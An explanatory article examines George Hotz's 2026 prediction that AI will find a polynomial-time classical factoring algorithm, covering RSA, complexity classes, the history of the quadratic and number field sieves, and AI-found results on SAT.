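# George Hotz's prediction that AI will find a polynomial-time factoring algorithm

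## What George Hotz predicted and the terms needed to follow it

Factoring a whole number means finding the prime numbers that multiply to it: 15 is 3 × 5, and 60 is 2 × 2 × 3 × 5. Small numbers are easy to factor, but as of early December 2026 nobody had published a way for ordinary computers to factor very large ones quickly. RSA, one of the most widely used systems for encrypting and signing data, is secure only as long as nobody has such a method. On 16 March 2026 the American programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot, predicted in *Polynomial Time Factoring Algorithm* that it is "just a matter of time" before artificial intelligence finds a factoring algorithm that runs in polynomial time on ordinary computers. Polynomial time is the usual meaning of "fast" in computer science.

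Hotz became famous in 2007, when at seventeen he unlocked an iPhone so that it would work with any phone company. *Machine Politics*, a New Yorker profile by Kushner (2012), describes that hack and his two later hacks of Sony's PlayStation 3. Sony sued him over the second in January 2011. Hotz later founded comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems. Since October 2020, he has been building tinygrad, a deliberately small software framework for running and training neural networks (geohot, 2025, *Five years of tinygrad*).

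His post on factoring is five short paragraphs written for readers who already know what polynomial time, SAT, P and BQP are.

### Input length, polynomial time and exponential time

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the running time grows as the input gets longer. For factoring, the input is the number N, and its length n is the number of binary digits, or bits, needed to write N down. N is far larger than n. In an RSA-2048 key, n is 2,048, while N has 617 decimal digits. The school method of factoring, which tries 2, 3, 5 and so on up to the square root of N, is impractical for a number this large because the square root itself has 309 digits.

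An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the input. *The Limits of Quantum Computers* gives the example of multiplying two n-digit numbers with pencil and paper. The number of steps grows like n², so numbers twice as long take about four times the work. With n³ growth, they would take about eight times the work, which is still tolerable. An exponential-time algorithm that needs 2^n steps takes twice as many with each extra bit of input.

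| Input length n | n³ steps | 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 2,048 | about 8.6 billion | about 3.2 × 10^616 |

For a 10-bit input, n³ and 2^n are almost equal, at 1,000 and 1,024 steps. A machine that performs a billion steps a second would finish n³ steps for a 2,048-bit input in under nine seconds, but it would need about 40 trillion years to finish 2^n steps for a 100-bit input.

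A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use, because "polynomial" places no limit on the size of the power. An algorithm that took n^50 steps would count, yet for a 2,048-bit number it would need 2^550 steps, far more than any computer could carry out. The fastest known factoring algorithms fall between polynomial and exponential, much slower than any polynomial and much faster than 2^n. *Scott Aaronson*, the Simons Foundation's profile of the complexity theorist, describes them as exponential, which is common shorthand.

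### Why RSA depends on factoring

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA publicly in 1977. It is a public-key (also called asymmetric) system, in which each user publishes one key and keeps another secret. To make the keys, the user picks two large primes at random and multiplies them to get N. The public key is N together with a number e. To encrypt a message, the sender turns it into a number, raises that number to the power e, divides the result by N and sends the remainder. Decrypting it requires a second exponent, d, which is the secret key.

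In a toy example with the primes 3 and 11, N is 33, and e can be 3. The product e × d must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), which is 20. The number 7 works for d, since 3 × 7 = 21. To send the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33, and takes the remainder, which is 4.

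The calculation of d used the two primes. Anyone can see that 33 is 3 × 11 and repeat the calculation, so this small key protects nothing. With a 2,048-bit N, an outsider who has only the public key would have to factor N, which no published method can do in a realistic time. Signatures use the same keys in reverse. The owner applies d to a document, and everyone else checks the result with e. Whoever factors N can therefore read the owner's messages and forge the owner's signature.

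If factoring becomes fast, RSA fails, but nobody has proved that factoring is the only way to break RSA, so it might in principle fail even if factoring stays hard. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, either. RSA's users assume it is because decades of attempts to find a fast method have failed.

Bryan (2026) is a philosopher and does not claim to be a number theorist. In *Is public-key encryption in danger of collapse?*, he compares public-key encryption to a brick on which the whole world balances, because nearly every online payment and health record relies on it. He uses RSA as his example because it came first. Some later systems, including the elliptic-curve cryptography used in Bitcoin, rely on other mathematical problems.

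### P, NP, SAT and BQP

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies these growth rates, sorts problems into classes. For convenience, it mostly works with yes-or-no questions. Factoring can be put in this form by asking whether N has a factor between 2 and some limit k, instead of asking for the factors themselves. One can find the smallest factor in at most about n such questions by halving the range each time, so a fast method for answering them also gives a fast method for factoring.

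P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Algorithm II*, lecture notes by xkunwu, defines NP as the class of problems with a polynomial-time "certifier", a procedure that quickly checks proposed evidence for a "yes" answer. Finding the evidence may be slow. For factoring, the evidence is a factor, which one division can check, so factoring belongs to NP.

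Every problem in P is also in NP, because a procedure that can solve the problem unaided can ignore the evidence and still confirm the answer. Running the check on every possible piece of evidence solves any problem in NP, but it takes exponential time. The P versus NP question, which carries a million-dollar prize, is whether there is always a method much faster than this exhaustive search. Aaronson told the Simons Foundation that mathematicians do not yet have the tools to prove that most of the problems they think are hard really are hard. Factoring is one of these problems, and no theorem rules out that it is in P.

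SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. The formula combines variables, each either true or false, with "and", "or" and "not". For example, "(A or B) and (not A or not B)" is true if A is true and B is false. If we add the conditions "(A or not B)" and "(not A or B)", no choice of values works. There are four combinations to try with two variables, and 2^n with n variables. In a restricted form called 3-SAT, the formula is a series of conditions joined by "and", and each condition consists of three variables joined by "or", any of which may have a "not" in front. 3-SAT is as hard as the general problem up to a polynomial factor.

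Hotz contrasts factoring with SAT, which is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Any problem in NP can be quickly translated into a SAT formula, so a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP, including factoring.

BQP is the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with only a small chance of error. An ordinary computation with random choices gives each possible outcome a probability, while a quantum computation gives it a number called an amplitude. Amplitudes can be negative as well as positive, so they can cancel one another, and a well-designed quantum algorithm makes the amplitudes of wrong answers mostly cancel. BQP contains all of P, and it also contains factoring, because the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast quantum algorithm for it in 1994. But Hotz's prediction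 is about classical computers, meaning non-quantum ones.

### The separate claims in the post

Hotz runs several claims together, and some could be right while others are wrong.

Hotz's main prediction is that AI will find a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. For this to come true, such an algorithm must exist, which is a mathematical question with a fixed answer, and AI must discover it, which is a forecast about technology. Hotz also guesses that the algorithm will take 500 lines of Python, a common programming language. The length matters a little because a hobbyist could copy and run a program that short. Kushner gives the same length for the program with which Hotz first got past the PlayStation 3's protections in 2010, though this may be a coincidence.

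Hotz thinks the algorithm exists because factoring has structure. In his view, existing methods already exploit that structure, but "poorly", and AI needs to see only somewhat further into it. He writes that SAT, by contrast, "may not have any defined structure". He also writes that he sees no reason why factoring should be hard, but there could still be an unknown obstacle.

He then says he believes "something even stronger", that P = BQP. On this view, a classical computer can do quickly everything a quantum computer can, and quantum computers only seem to have an advantage because nobody has found the right classical algorithms yet. He argues that a computer made of rolling balls and levers is slower than the best silicon chip but belongs to the same complexity class, so he finds it hard to believe that using lasers and extreme cold would put a computer in a different one. He describes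 quantum computing as a kind of sampling in which amplitudes cancel, and he bets that some classical trick can simulate it efficiently.

If P = BQP, then a polynomial-time classical factoring algorithm exists, because factoring is in BQP. The converse does not follow, since finding such an algorithm would not show that every other problem in BQP is in P. Hotz tells readers that they can reject his views on quantum computers and still accept his prediction about factoring.

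Hotz bases his timing on the history of PRIMES, the problem of deciding whether a number is prime without having to find its factors. Nobody proved that PRIMES is in P until 2002. Hotz suggests that factoring, a closely related problem, could well turn out to be in P too after a similarly long wait, and that AI could help people find the algorithm sooner.

Hotz ends the post by recommending that whoever comes to possess the algorithm release it to the world, and he promises that person the reputation of "a hero and a liberator". He expects that it would immediately become impossible to tell who owns which cryptocurrency, who may log in to which computers, and what software an iPhone has to run. He welcomes this because, in his view, public-key cryptography enforces class divides and lets manufacturers make hardware worse for its owners. He is "kind of hoping" that public-key cryptography,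 which includes much more than RSA, is theoretically impossible. He compares the result to the Jubilee, which in the Hebrew Bible is every fiftieth year, when slaves went free and land returned to its original holders.

The recommendation has some history. Kushner reports that in January 2011 Hotz had a method for taking full control of the PlayStation 3 and hesitated over whether to post it. He wrote code to stop his hack from running pirated games, asked friends in an online chat what they thought, and then uploaded the hack. Later that year he told Kushner that he hacked out of boredom and had no ideology. The 2026 post is much more ideological and shows no comparable hesitation.

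### Two timescales and the conditions for being right

Hotz gives two timescales in a single paragraph and does not reconcile them. He writes that the algorithm is "just a few models away", then asks whether anyone really thinks that factoring will not fall in "a decade or two", which from March 2026 means between 2036 and 2046. A few models can pass very quickly. By 30 November 2026, geohot (2026) was looking back on the time of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 as a finished era in *AI is Now Smarter than Me*. He may intend the longer period as a safe claim for sceptics and the shorter one as what he hopes for, though nothing in the post confirms this.

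Hotz attaches no probability to either date. The phrase "a matter of time" sets no deadline, so only a proof that factoring lies outside P could refute it. The post contains no sketch of a method and no experimental results, and its arguments rest on analogy and on Hotz's sense of what is plausible. He does keep a public code repository, geohot/factoring, for the search itself. The footer of his blog describes it as "a home for poorly researched ideas" that he keeps repeating anyway, so he isn't presenting the post as scholarship.

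Read literally, the prediction requires an algorithm that runs on a classical computer and factors every N in time polynomial in n. Shor's algorithm does not qualify, however good quantum hardware becomes, because it runs on a quantum computer. A classical method that is faster than the present ones but does not reach polynomial time would not qualify either. Nor would factoring a record-breaking number, since a single success doesn't show how the running time grows.

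For the prediction to come true, AI must also be what finds the algorithm. Hotz does not say how much human help he would allow. A natural reading is that the decisive idea must come from the AI, even if people chose the problem and checked the answer.

He also doesn't say whether the polynomial bound needs a proof or whether working code would be enough, though his reference to 500 lines of Python suggests that he has working code in mind. The social consequences he describes require an algorithm that is fast in practice, and a polynomial-time algorithm may not be. One with a running time of n^50 would make his mathematical prediction correct but would be too slow to unlock an iPhone.

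The prediction does not require the algorithm to be published. If a company already held one in secret, the prediction would have come true and outsiders could not tell. Rumours of this kind circulated about OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026. *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026), from the cryptocurrency news site The Defiant, reported that as of 25 November there was no public confirmation that either company had a polynomial-time factoring algorithm.

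## How the best known factoring algorithms use the structure of numbers

Hotz's technical reason for his prediction is that existing algorithms use the structure of factoring, but do so "poorly". In his post, the words "structure of the problem" link to Wikipedia's article on the quadratic sieve, an algorithm from 1981. Its successor, the number field sieve, builds on the same idea and is faster for numbers as large as those in RSA keys.

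### Trial division and the difference of squares

Trial division, the method taught in school, tries one divisor after another. If N is the product of two primes of similar size, as in RSA, this takes about √N steps. Pomerance, in *Smooth Numbers and the Quadratic Sieve*, calls that an enormous calculation even for a thirty-digit N. Wagstaff's history of factoring describes a shortcut that skips every multiple of 2 and 3 by raising the divisor by 2 and 4 in turn. This avoids two-thirds of the divisions, which hardly matters when a 2,048-bit N needs about 2^1024 of them.

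A different approach uses the algebraic rule that a² − b² = (a − b) × (a + b). Carl Pomerance, the American mathematician who invented the quadratic sieve, had five minutes to factor 8051 at a school mathematics contest around 1960. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls that he looked for a trick, started trial division too late and missed the problem. The trick was to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

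Every odd composite number is a difference of two squares, and Pierre de Fermat used this to factor numbers in the seventeenth century. *Historical Background of the Number Field Sieve Factoring Method* gives his example, 2,027,651,281 = 44,021 × 46,061. Fermat's method is quick when the two factors are close together, as they are here. When they aren't, as with most numbers, finding the two squares can take far longer than trial division.

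### Two squares with the same remainder

Fermat looked for two squares whose difference is N, but modern methods only need the difference to be a multiple of N. Seelhoff used this idea in 1886, and Maurice Kraitchik developed it in the 1920s.

Pomerance's textbook example is N = 1649. The first squares above 1649 are 41², 42² and 43², which leave remainders of 32, 115 and 200 when divided by 1649. None of these remainders is a square, so Fermat's method would have to continue to 57². But 32 × 200 is 6400, which is 80². Remainders multiply as the numbers they come from do, so (41 × 43)² leaves the same remainder as 80². Since 41 × 43 is 1763, which leaves a remainder of 114, 114² and 80² also leave the same remainder, and their difference is a multiple of 1649.

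That difference is (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194, which equals 4 × 1649. Neither 34 nor 194 is a multiple of 1649, but their product is, so each must be divisible by a different one of 1649's two prime factors. The greatest common divisor of 34 and 1649 (the largest number that divides both) is 17, and 1649 = 17 × 97. Euclid's algorithm finds greatest common divisors about as fast as a computer can multiply.

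Some pairs of squares that leave the same remainder do not give a factor of N. For N = 2041, one combination produces 601² and 1440², but 601 + 1440 is N itself, and the difference shares no factor with N except 1. If N is odd and has at least two different prime factors, at least half of all such pairs do give a factor, so an algorithm that finds a useless pair looks for another.

### Why smooth numbers decide the running time

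In the example, 32 and 200 were easy to combine because they have only small prime factors, with 32 equal to 2⁵ and 200 equal to 2³ × 5². A number is a square when each of its prime factors appears an even number of times, and in 32 × 200 the prime 2 appears eight times and the prime 5 twice. The remainder 115 is 5 × 23. Using it would require another remainder divisible by 23, and multiples of a large prime are rare.

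A number is smooth if all its prime factors are below a chosen limit. John Brillhart and Michael Morrison found a systematic way to combine smooth numbers into a square. If k primes lie below the limit, each smooth number gets a row of k zeros and ones that records whether each prime appears an even or an odd number of times in its factorization. By linear algebra, any k + 1 such rows include a group whose entries add up to an even number in every column, so the product of the corresponding numbers is a square. The method doesn't require trying every combination, so the slow part is collecting enough smooth numbers.

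Smooth numbers quickly become rare as the limit on their prime factors falls. About 30% of numbers have no prime factor above their square root. Among numbers up to X, the share whose prime factors are all below the u-th root of X is very roughly 1 in u^u, which is one in ten billion for the tenth root.

The choice of limit is therefore a compromise, because a lower limit reduces how many smooth numbers the algorithm needs but makes them harder to find. If the numbers it examines go up to X, it needs roughly X^(1/u) smooth numbers and must examine roughly u^u candidates to find each one, so the total work is roughly X^(1/u) times u^u. At the best choice of u, this is about exp(√(2 ln X ln ln X)), where ln is the natural logarithm and exp(y) means e^y. The formula depends on N only through X, so finding a way to work with smaller numbers makes the method faster.

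### What the two sieves changed

The continued fraction method, which Morrison and Brillhart made practical in the 1970s, already combined smooth numbers in this way. But it tested each candidate by trial division, and wasted nearly all that effort on candidates that were not smooth.

In 1981 Pomerance found a way to avoid this. The numbers x² − N, for x just above √N, have a regular pattern of divisors. For example, if N has remainder 4 when divided by 7, then 7 divides x² − N exactly when x has remainder 2 or 5. A program can go straight to those values of x and skip the rest, as the ancient sieve of Eratosthenes does when it crosses out multiples to find primes. Checking whether a number is smooth then takes, on average, little more time than reading it.

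The result was the quadratic sieve, which doubled the length of the numbers that people could factor. Its work also divides easily among many computers. In 1994 volunteers on the internet used it to factor RSA-129 in about eight months. This 129-digit challenge number had been declared safe for 40 quadrillion years in a 1970s magazine column.

The quadratic sieve still has to find smooth numbers among candidates slightly larger than √N, which are more than a thousand bits long when N has 2,048 bits. *Sieve-based factoring*, a set of lecture slides, gives the size of these candidates as the reason the method is no faster, and adds that nobody knew how to get smaller ones from quadratic polynomials.

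The number field sieve gets them by working in a larger system than the ordinary whole numbers, an idea John Pollard described in a letter he circulated in 1988. A number field extends ordinary arithmetic with a new number that solves some polynomial equation. The simplest example adds i, the square root of −1, and 5 is no longer prime there because it equals (2 + i) × (2 − i). For factoring, one chooses a polynomial f and an ordinary whole number m such that f(m) is a multiple of N. The new number, α, is a solution of f(x) = 0. Replacing α with m then turns any calculation in the larger system into an ordinary calculation with remainders on division by N, and squares remain squares.

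The algorithm examines pairs of small whole numbers a and b. Each pair gives an element a − bα in the larger system and an ordinary number a − bm. The algorithm looks for a set of pairs for which the product of the elements is a square in the larger system and the product of the ordinary numbers is also a square. Replacing α by m in the first square gives an ordinary square with the same remainder as the second, and the last step is the same as for 1649. Each pair has to pass two smoothness tests, but the numbers involved are so much smaller that, for large N, both tests together are easier to pass than the quadratic sieve's single one.

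Pollard designed his method for numbers close to a perfect power, for which a convenient polynomial is easy to find. In spring 1990, Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and Mark Manasse used it to complete the factorisation of 2^512 + 1. By then Joe Buhler, Hendrik Lenstra and Pomerance had worked out how to extend the method to all numbers, with help from an idea of Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA. In April 1996 the general version factored a 130-digit challenge number in about 15% of the computer time the quadratic sieve would have needed.

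Numbers of a special form are still easier to factor than others, and so are numbers with one fairly small prime factor, which Hendrik Lenstra's 1985 elliptic curve method is good at finding. RSA keys have neither property because their two primes are large, random and about equal in size, so an algorithm that breaks RSA has to use structure that all whole numbers share.

### Measuring the gain with L-notation

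Number theorists place the sieves on a scale that runs from polynomial to exponential time:

L_N[a, c] = exp(c (ln N)^a (ln ln N)^(1−a))

If a is 0, L_N[a, c] becomes (ln N)^c, which is polynomial because ln N is proportional to the bit length n. If a is 1, it becomes N^c, which is exponential. Trial division takes √N steps, so its running time is L_N[1, 1/2]. When a is between 0 and 1, it affects the running time much more than c does for very large N.

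Each sieve's position on the scale follows from the size, X, of the numbers it examines. The quadratic sieve examines numbers of about √N, so ln X is about half of ln N, and the formula exp(√(2 ln X ln ln X)) becomes L_N[1/2, 1]. In the number field sieve, ln X grows only like (ln N)^(2/3), apart from smaller factors. The square root in the formula halves that exponent, so a is 1/3.

For a 2,048-bit N, ln N is about 1,420 and ln ln N is about 7.26. With these values, and ignoring lower-order terms, the formulas give the following numbers of steps.

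| Method | Date | Running time | Steps for a 2,048-bit N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial division | before 1600 | L_N[1, 1/2] | 2^1024 |
| Continued fraction method | 1975 | L_N[1/2, 1.414] | 2^207 |
| Quadratic sieve | 1981 | L_N[1/2, 1] | 2^146 |
| Number field sieve | about 1990 | L_N[1/3, 1.923] | 2^117 |
| Coppersmith's variant of it | 1993 | L_N[1/3, 1.902] | 2^116 |

These figures are good for comparing methods but not for calculating how much computation an attack needs, since the lower-order terms can be large and a "step" is not a fixed amount of work. They can still give a rough idea. For RSA-129, the quadratic sieve formula gives about 6 × 10^17 steps, and Pomerance reports that the actual factorization took more than 10^17.

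The number field sieve's running time still grows much faster than any polynomial. The formula gives 2^117 steps for a 2,048-bit N. Doubling the length to 4,096 bits multiplies that number by more than 800 billion, while an n³ algorithm would take eight times as long.

### Proved and heuristic running times

Every entry in the table except trial division is heuristic, meaning it rests on assumptions nobody has proved. The main one for the quadratic sieve is that the numbers x² − N are smooth as often as random numbers of the same size. This has roughly held in practice. Someone who wants to break a key doesn't need a proof, because one multiplication confirms a factor however the algorithm found it. Pomerance compares factoring to an experimental science for this reason.

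For decades, the unconditional results, meaning running times with a complete proof, were much weaker. Pollard and Volker Strassen had found deterministic algorithms, which use no randomness, that take about N^(1/4) steps. Harvey improved this to about N^(1/5) in 2021, according to *On Factoring and Power Divisor Problems via Rank-3 Lattices* (2025). For a 2,048-bit N, that is still about 2^410 steps.

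Algorithms that make random choices did better. Hendrik Lenstra and Pomerance proved that one such algorithm has an expected running time of L_N[1/2, 1]. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) dates this result to 1992. Their algorithm is slower in practice than the quadratic sieve, which has the same formula but better lower-order terms.

Proving the same for the number field sieve was harder. *Rigorous Analysis of a Randomised Number Field Sieve* (2018) proves how long a randomised version takes to find two squares with the same remainder. It gives evidence, but no general proof, that the pairs would be useful ones like 114 and 80.

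Both proved records were broken in autumn 2026. Rousseau (2026) broke the deterministic record in *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)*. In *Las Vegas, Monte Carlo, and Integer Factorization*, Cook (2026) describes the algorithm that broke the randomised record as slower than the number field sieve.

A proved running time guarantees that one algorithm will take no longer than stated. A faster algorithm could still exist, so all of these results are compatible with Hotz's prediction.

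### Whether the sieves use the structure poorly

"Poorly" is unfair compared with trial division, because the number field sieve reduces the work for a 2,048-bit N from 2^1024 steps to 2^117 through mathematics alone. But Hotz has a point if the standard is a practical polynomial-time algorithm, since n³ steps for the same number would be only about 2^33.

Hotz could also point to Shor's quantum algorithm, which is fast and does not look for smooth numbers. So numbers have useful structure that the sieves do not exploit, though it may be of no use on a classical computer.

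The dates of these improvements give Hotz's prediction less support. Between 1975 and about 1990 the best heuristic running time improved three times, and the last improvement lowered a from 1/2 to 1/3. In the 36 years since, nobody has published a general classical method with a lower a. Don Coppersmith's variant lowered only the constant, from 1.923 to 1.902. On 26 November 2026 Cook still called the number field sieve the fastest method in common use. Epoch AI's *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms* lists a substantial improvement on the existing methods as an unsolved problem.

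The record for the largest number factored continues to rise. The latest is RSA-896, a 270-digit number that an Anthropic researcher factored with the help of the AI model Claude (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). RSA-2048 is still too large for classical computers to factor.

One explanation for the long standstill is that the approach is nearly exhausted. In support of this, Pomerance proved that an algorithm that draws random numbers below X until some of them multiply to a square is unlikely to succeed in far fewer than about exp(√(2 ln X ln ln X)) draws, even if it doesn't restrict itself to smooth numbers. Cleverer ways of combining the numbers would therefore gain little. To do much better, an algorithm has to work with smaller numbers, find numbers that are better than random ones, or give up this kind of search. The theorem covers only this kind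 of search, so it doesn't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm. But it counts against Hotz's phrase "a little bit further", because lowering the exponent in the running time from 1/2 to 1/3 required a different number system, and polynomial time would mean lowering it from 1/3 to 0.

The other explanation is that the next idea exists but nobody has had it yet. The history of the number field sieve gives this some support, because experts underrated the method at first. Pomerance admits that he was not keen on it initially because it seemed to work for only a few numbers. In summer 1989, he estimated how fast it would be if someone could make it work for all numbers, and the result astounded him. Around 1990, most specialists, including Adleman, still considered the general version purely speculative. Six years later, it held the factoring record.

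## Whether factoring is easier than SAT

Hotz writes twice in the first paragraph of the geohot post that factoring "isn't like SAT". Complexity theorists make the same distinction, for a more precise reason. They can prove that factoring is no harder than SAT, up to a polynomial factor, and they have good evidence that, unlike SAT, it is not NP-complete. Neither point shows that factoring is in P. In October 2026, AI models also found an unexpected way to speed up SAT.

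### Short proofs for both answers

In the yes-or-no version of factoring, the question is whether N has a factor greater than 1 and below a limit k. For N = 91 and k = 10, the answer is yes, and the factor 7 is the proof, since 7 × 13 = 91.

If k is 7, the answer is no. Trying every number from 2 to 6 would prove that, but for an RSA-sized N there would be far too many numbers to try. The full factorization, 7 × 13, is a much shorter proof. Anyone can multiply the two numbers to get 91, check that both are prime, and see that neither is below 7. A whole number has only one prime factorization, so 91 has no factor between 1 and 7.

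Without the check for primality, someone could offer 1001 = 11 × 91 as proof that 1001 has no factor below 11, although 7 divides 91. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short proof that it is prime, and a polynomial-time algorithm known since 2002 can check primality without being given such a proof.

A problem is in the class coNP if its "no" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. Factoring is in coNP as well as NP, because the factorization itself proves a "no". That doesn't make the proof easy to find, since the factorization is what an attacker is looking for.

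SAT seems to be different from factoring. A choice of values that makes the formula true is a short proof of a "yes", but nobody knows a kind of proof that is short for every "no". Listing every combination of values and showing that each one fails would prove a "no", but with 300 variables the list has 2^300 entries.

Most researchers doubt that factoring is NP-complete, because that would make NP and coNP the same class, which they also doubt. If factoring were NP-complete, a fast algorithm could turn any SAT formula into a factoring question with the same answer. If the formula could not be made true, the answer to the factoring question would be no, and a factorization would be a short proof of it. Every problem in NP translates into SAT, so every problem in NP would have short proofs for both answers, and NP would equal coNP. Nobody has proved that NP and coNP differ, or that factoring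 is not NP-complete. A proof that NP and coNP differ would also show that P and NP differ, because if P equaled NP, a fast algorithm could determine both "yes" and "no" answers for every problem in NP, and NP would equal coNP.

Unique factorization is probably the best argument for Hotz's contrast between factoring and SAT. It gives every whole number a compact description that determines all its factors, and as far as anyone knows, Boolean formulas have nothing comparable.

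### Factoring as a SAT formula

A program can turn a factoring problem into a SAT formula by describing long multiplication. The formula has a variable for each binary digit of the two unknown factors and for each intermediate digit and carry. Its conditions define how each digit follows from the others and require the result to be N. For N = 15 (1111 in binary), one condition is that both factors end in 1, since otherwise the product would be even. Any choice of values that makes the formula true gives two factors of N.

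A polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would therefore factor numbers in polynomial time. But nobody knows how to turn an arbitrary formula into a number whose factors reveal whether the formula can be true, so even a very fast factoring algorithm would not settle whether SAT can be solved in polynomial time, which is the P versus NP question.

Translating factoring into SAT also makes the problem longer. Long multiplication of two 1,024-bit factors involves about a million products of single digits, so a formula for an RSA-2048 key that uses this method has at least about a million variables. A SAT algorithm has to be much better than exhaustive search on those variables just to match trial division, which needs about 2^1024 steps. Programs called SAT solvers can handle some industrial formulas with millions of variables because those formulas are often much easier than the worst case, but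 formulas that encode the factoring of large numbers are among the standard hard tests for these programs.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. It means that some SAT formulas are hard if P and NP differ, but many others may still be easy. RSA, by contrast, is secure only if nearly all products of two large random primes are hard to factor.

### Problems between P and NP-complete

A problem that isn't NP-complete may still be hard. In 1975 Richard Ladner proved that if P and NP differ, then NP contains problems that are neither in P nor NP-complete. Factoring is one of the main candidates for these "intermediate" problems. It is in both NP and coNP, but so is every problem in P, so this doesn't settle whether factoring is in P or intermediate. PRIMES was known to be in both classes for 27 years before anyone proved that it was in P.

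Hotz sees "no reason" why factoring should be hard, but nobody has proved that SAT is hard either. The field relies instead on conjectures such as P ≠ NP, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016). The blog post *Things We Did Not Know How to Compute* (2023) reports that most theorists believe P ≠ NP. There are exceptions, such as the complexity theorist Dick Lipton, whom Aaronson names as a public agnostic in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*.

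Graph isomorphism is the intermediate problem most often mentioned alongside factoring. It asks whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes, for example whether two diagrams show the same molecule. Trying every way of matching the nodes takes more than exponential time. By 1983 researchers had reduced the exponent to roughly the square root of n, the number of nodes, but the general bound hardly moved for the next three decades. In 2015 László Babai announced a quasi-polynomial algorithm, whose running time is like n^(log n). This grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. He had to repair the proof in January 2017. *Deterministic n^O(log n) Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (November 2026) lowers the bound to n^O(log n).

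Hotz could fairly cite this history. An intermediate problem went about as long without a faster algorithm as factoring has, and then one new idea brought the running time close to polynomial.

But graph isomorphism was easy in practice long before Babai's theorem. According to *waves hazards and guesses* (2016), Babai has stressed that existing programs almost always solve it extremely well, and he predicts that his own method will never be as efficient. His theorem confirmed that a problem with few hard cases was not very hard, whereas a fast factoring algorithm would have to work on the numbers in RSA keys, which no known practical method can factor.

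A quasi-polynomial factoring algorithm would also fall short of Hotz's prediction, and it might not break RSA. If it took n^(log₂ n) steps to factor an n-bit number, a 2,048-bit number would need 2^121 steps, about 16 times the 2^117 given by the formula for the number field sieve. At 4,096 bits it would take fewer steps than the sieve, 2^144 against about 2^156.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

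Exhaustive search for a solution to a 3-SAT formula with v variables (the papers on SAT call this number n) takes 2^v steps. Faster methods have existed for decades, such as a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer that takes about 1.618^v steps (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). That is far fewer steps, but each extra variable still multiplies the work by a fixed factor.

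In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with v variables needs at least 2^(cv) steps in the worst case. If it is true, better algorithms could lower the multiplier from 1.618, but could not bring it arbitrarily close to 1. The hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP because it rules out all subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT, not just polynomial-time ones. Researchers have used it to argue that hundreds of other problems are hard.

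It is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found an algorithm that takes 2^(O(v log log v / √log v)) steps, apart from a polynomial factor. The O stands for an unspecified constant. Because √log v eventually outgrows log log v, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of v, so no fixed c can work. Mathematicians write this as 2^(o(v)). The algorithm uses no randomness and counts all the solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

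A model at Anthropic independently found a similar result. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates the core algorithm to 16 October and credits it to an internal Claude research model, which produced 14 million tokens (word fragments) with no human input. Staff then worked with Claude on the presentation. The preprint site lists the text as mainly AI-generated and human understanding of it as "some parts".

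*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods. Each condition in the formula scores 1 if a choice of values for the variables satisfies it and 0 if not. The product of the scores is 1 if the choice is a solution and 0 otherwise, so adding up the products over every choice gives the number of solutions. If the variables fell into separate groups with no condition in common, one could count the solutions for each group and multiply the counts. Hard formulas don't split like this, because their conditions link all the variables.

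The algorithm changes the formula until it does split, and then works back to the original. In Dias and Lima's example the conditions are "A or B" and "B or C", and five of the eight possible choices satisfy both. They replace B in the second condition with a blend, (1 − T) × B + T × C, where T is adjustable. At T = 0 the formula is unchanged, and at T = 1 the second condition depends only on C, so the formula splits. A and B then have three solutions and C has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. For any T the total is 5 − 2T, a straight line. The line's height and slope at T = 1, where counting is easy, give its height at T = 0, which is 5, the correct count.

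For a large formula, the line becomes a more complicated curve, and the splits are never quite clean. Most of the proof is about limiting the effects of these two complications. An appendix gives a second method, which combines tables of numbers along a network and yields the slightly better bound that OpenAI announced.

### Checking the proof

Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A Lean proof can still mislead people if the formal statement doesn't mean what they think. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined OpenAI's formal statement and found it correct, though for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

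OpenAI also asked outside experts to organise the study of its new results. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding. For this manuscript, OpenAI arranged to work with Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, and with Ryan Williams.

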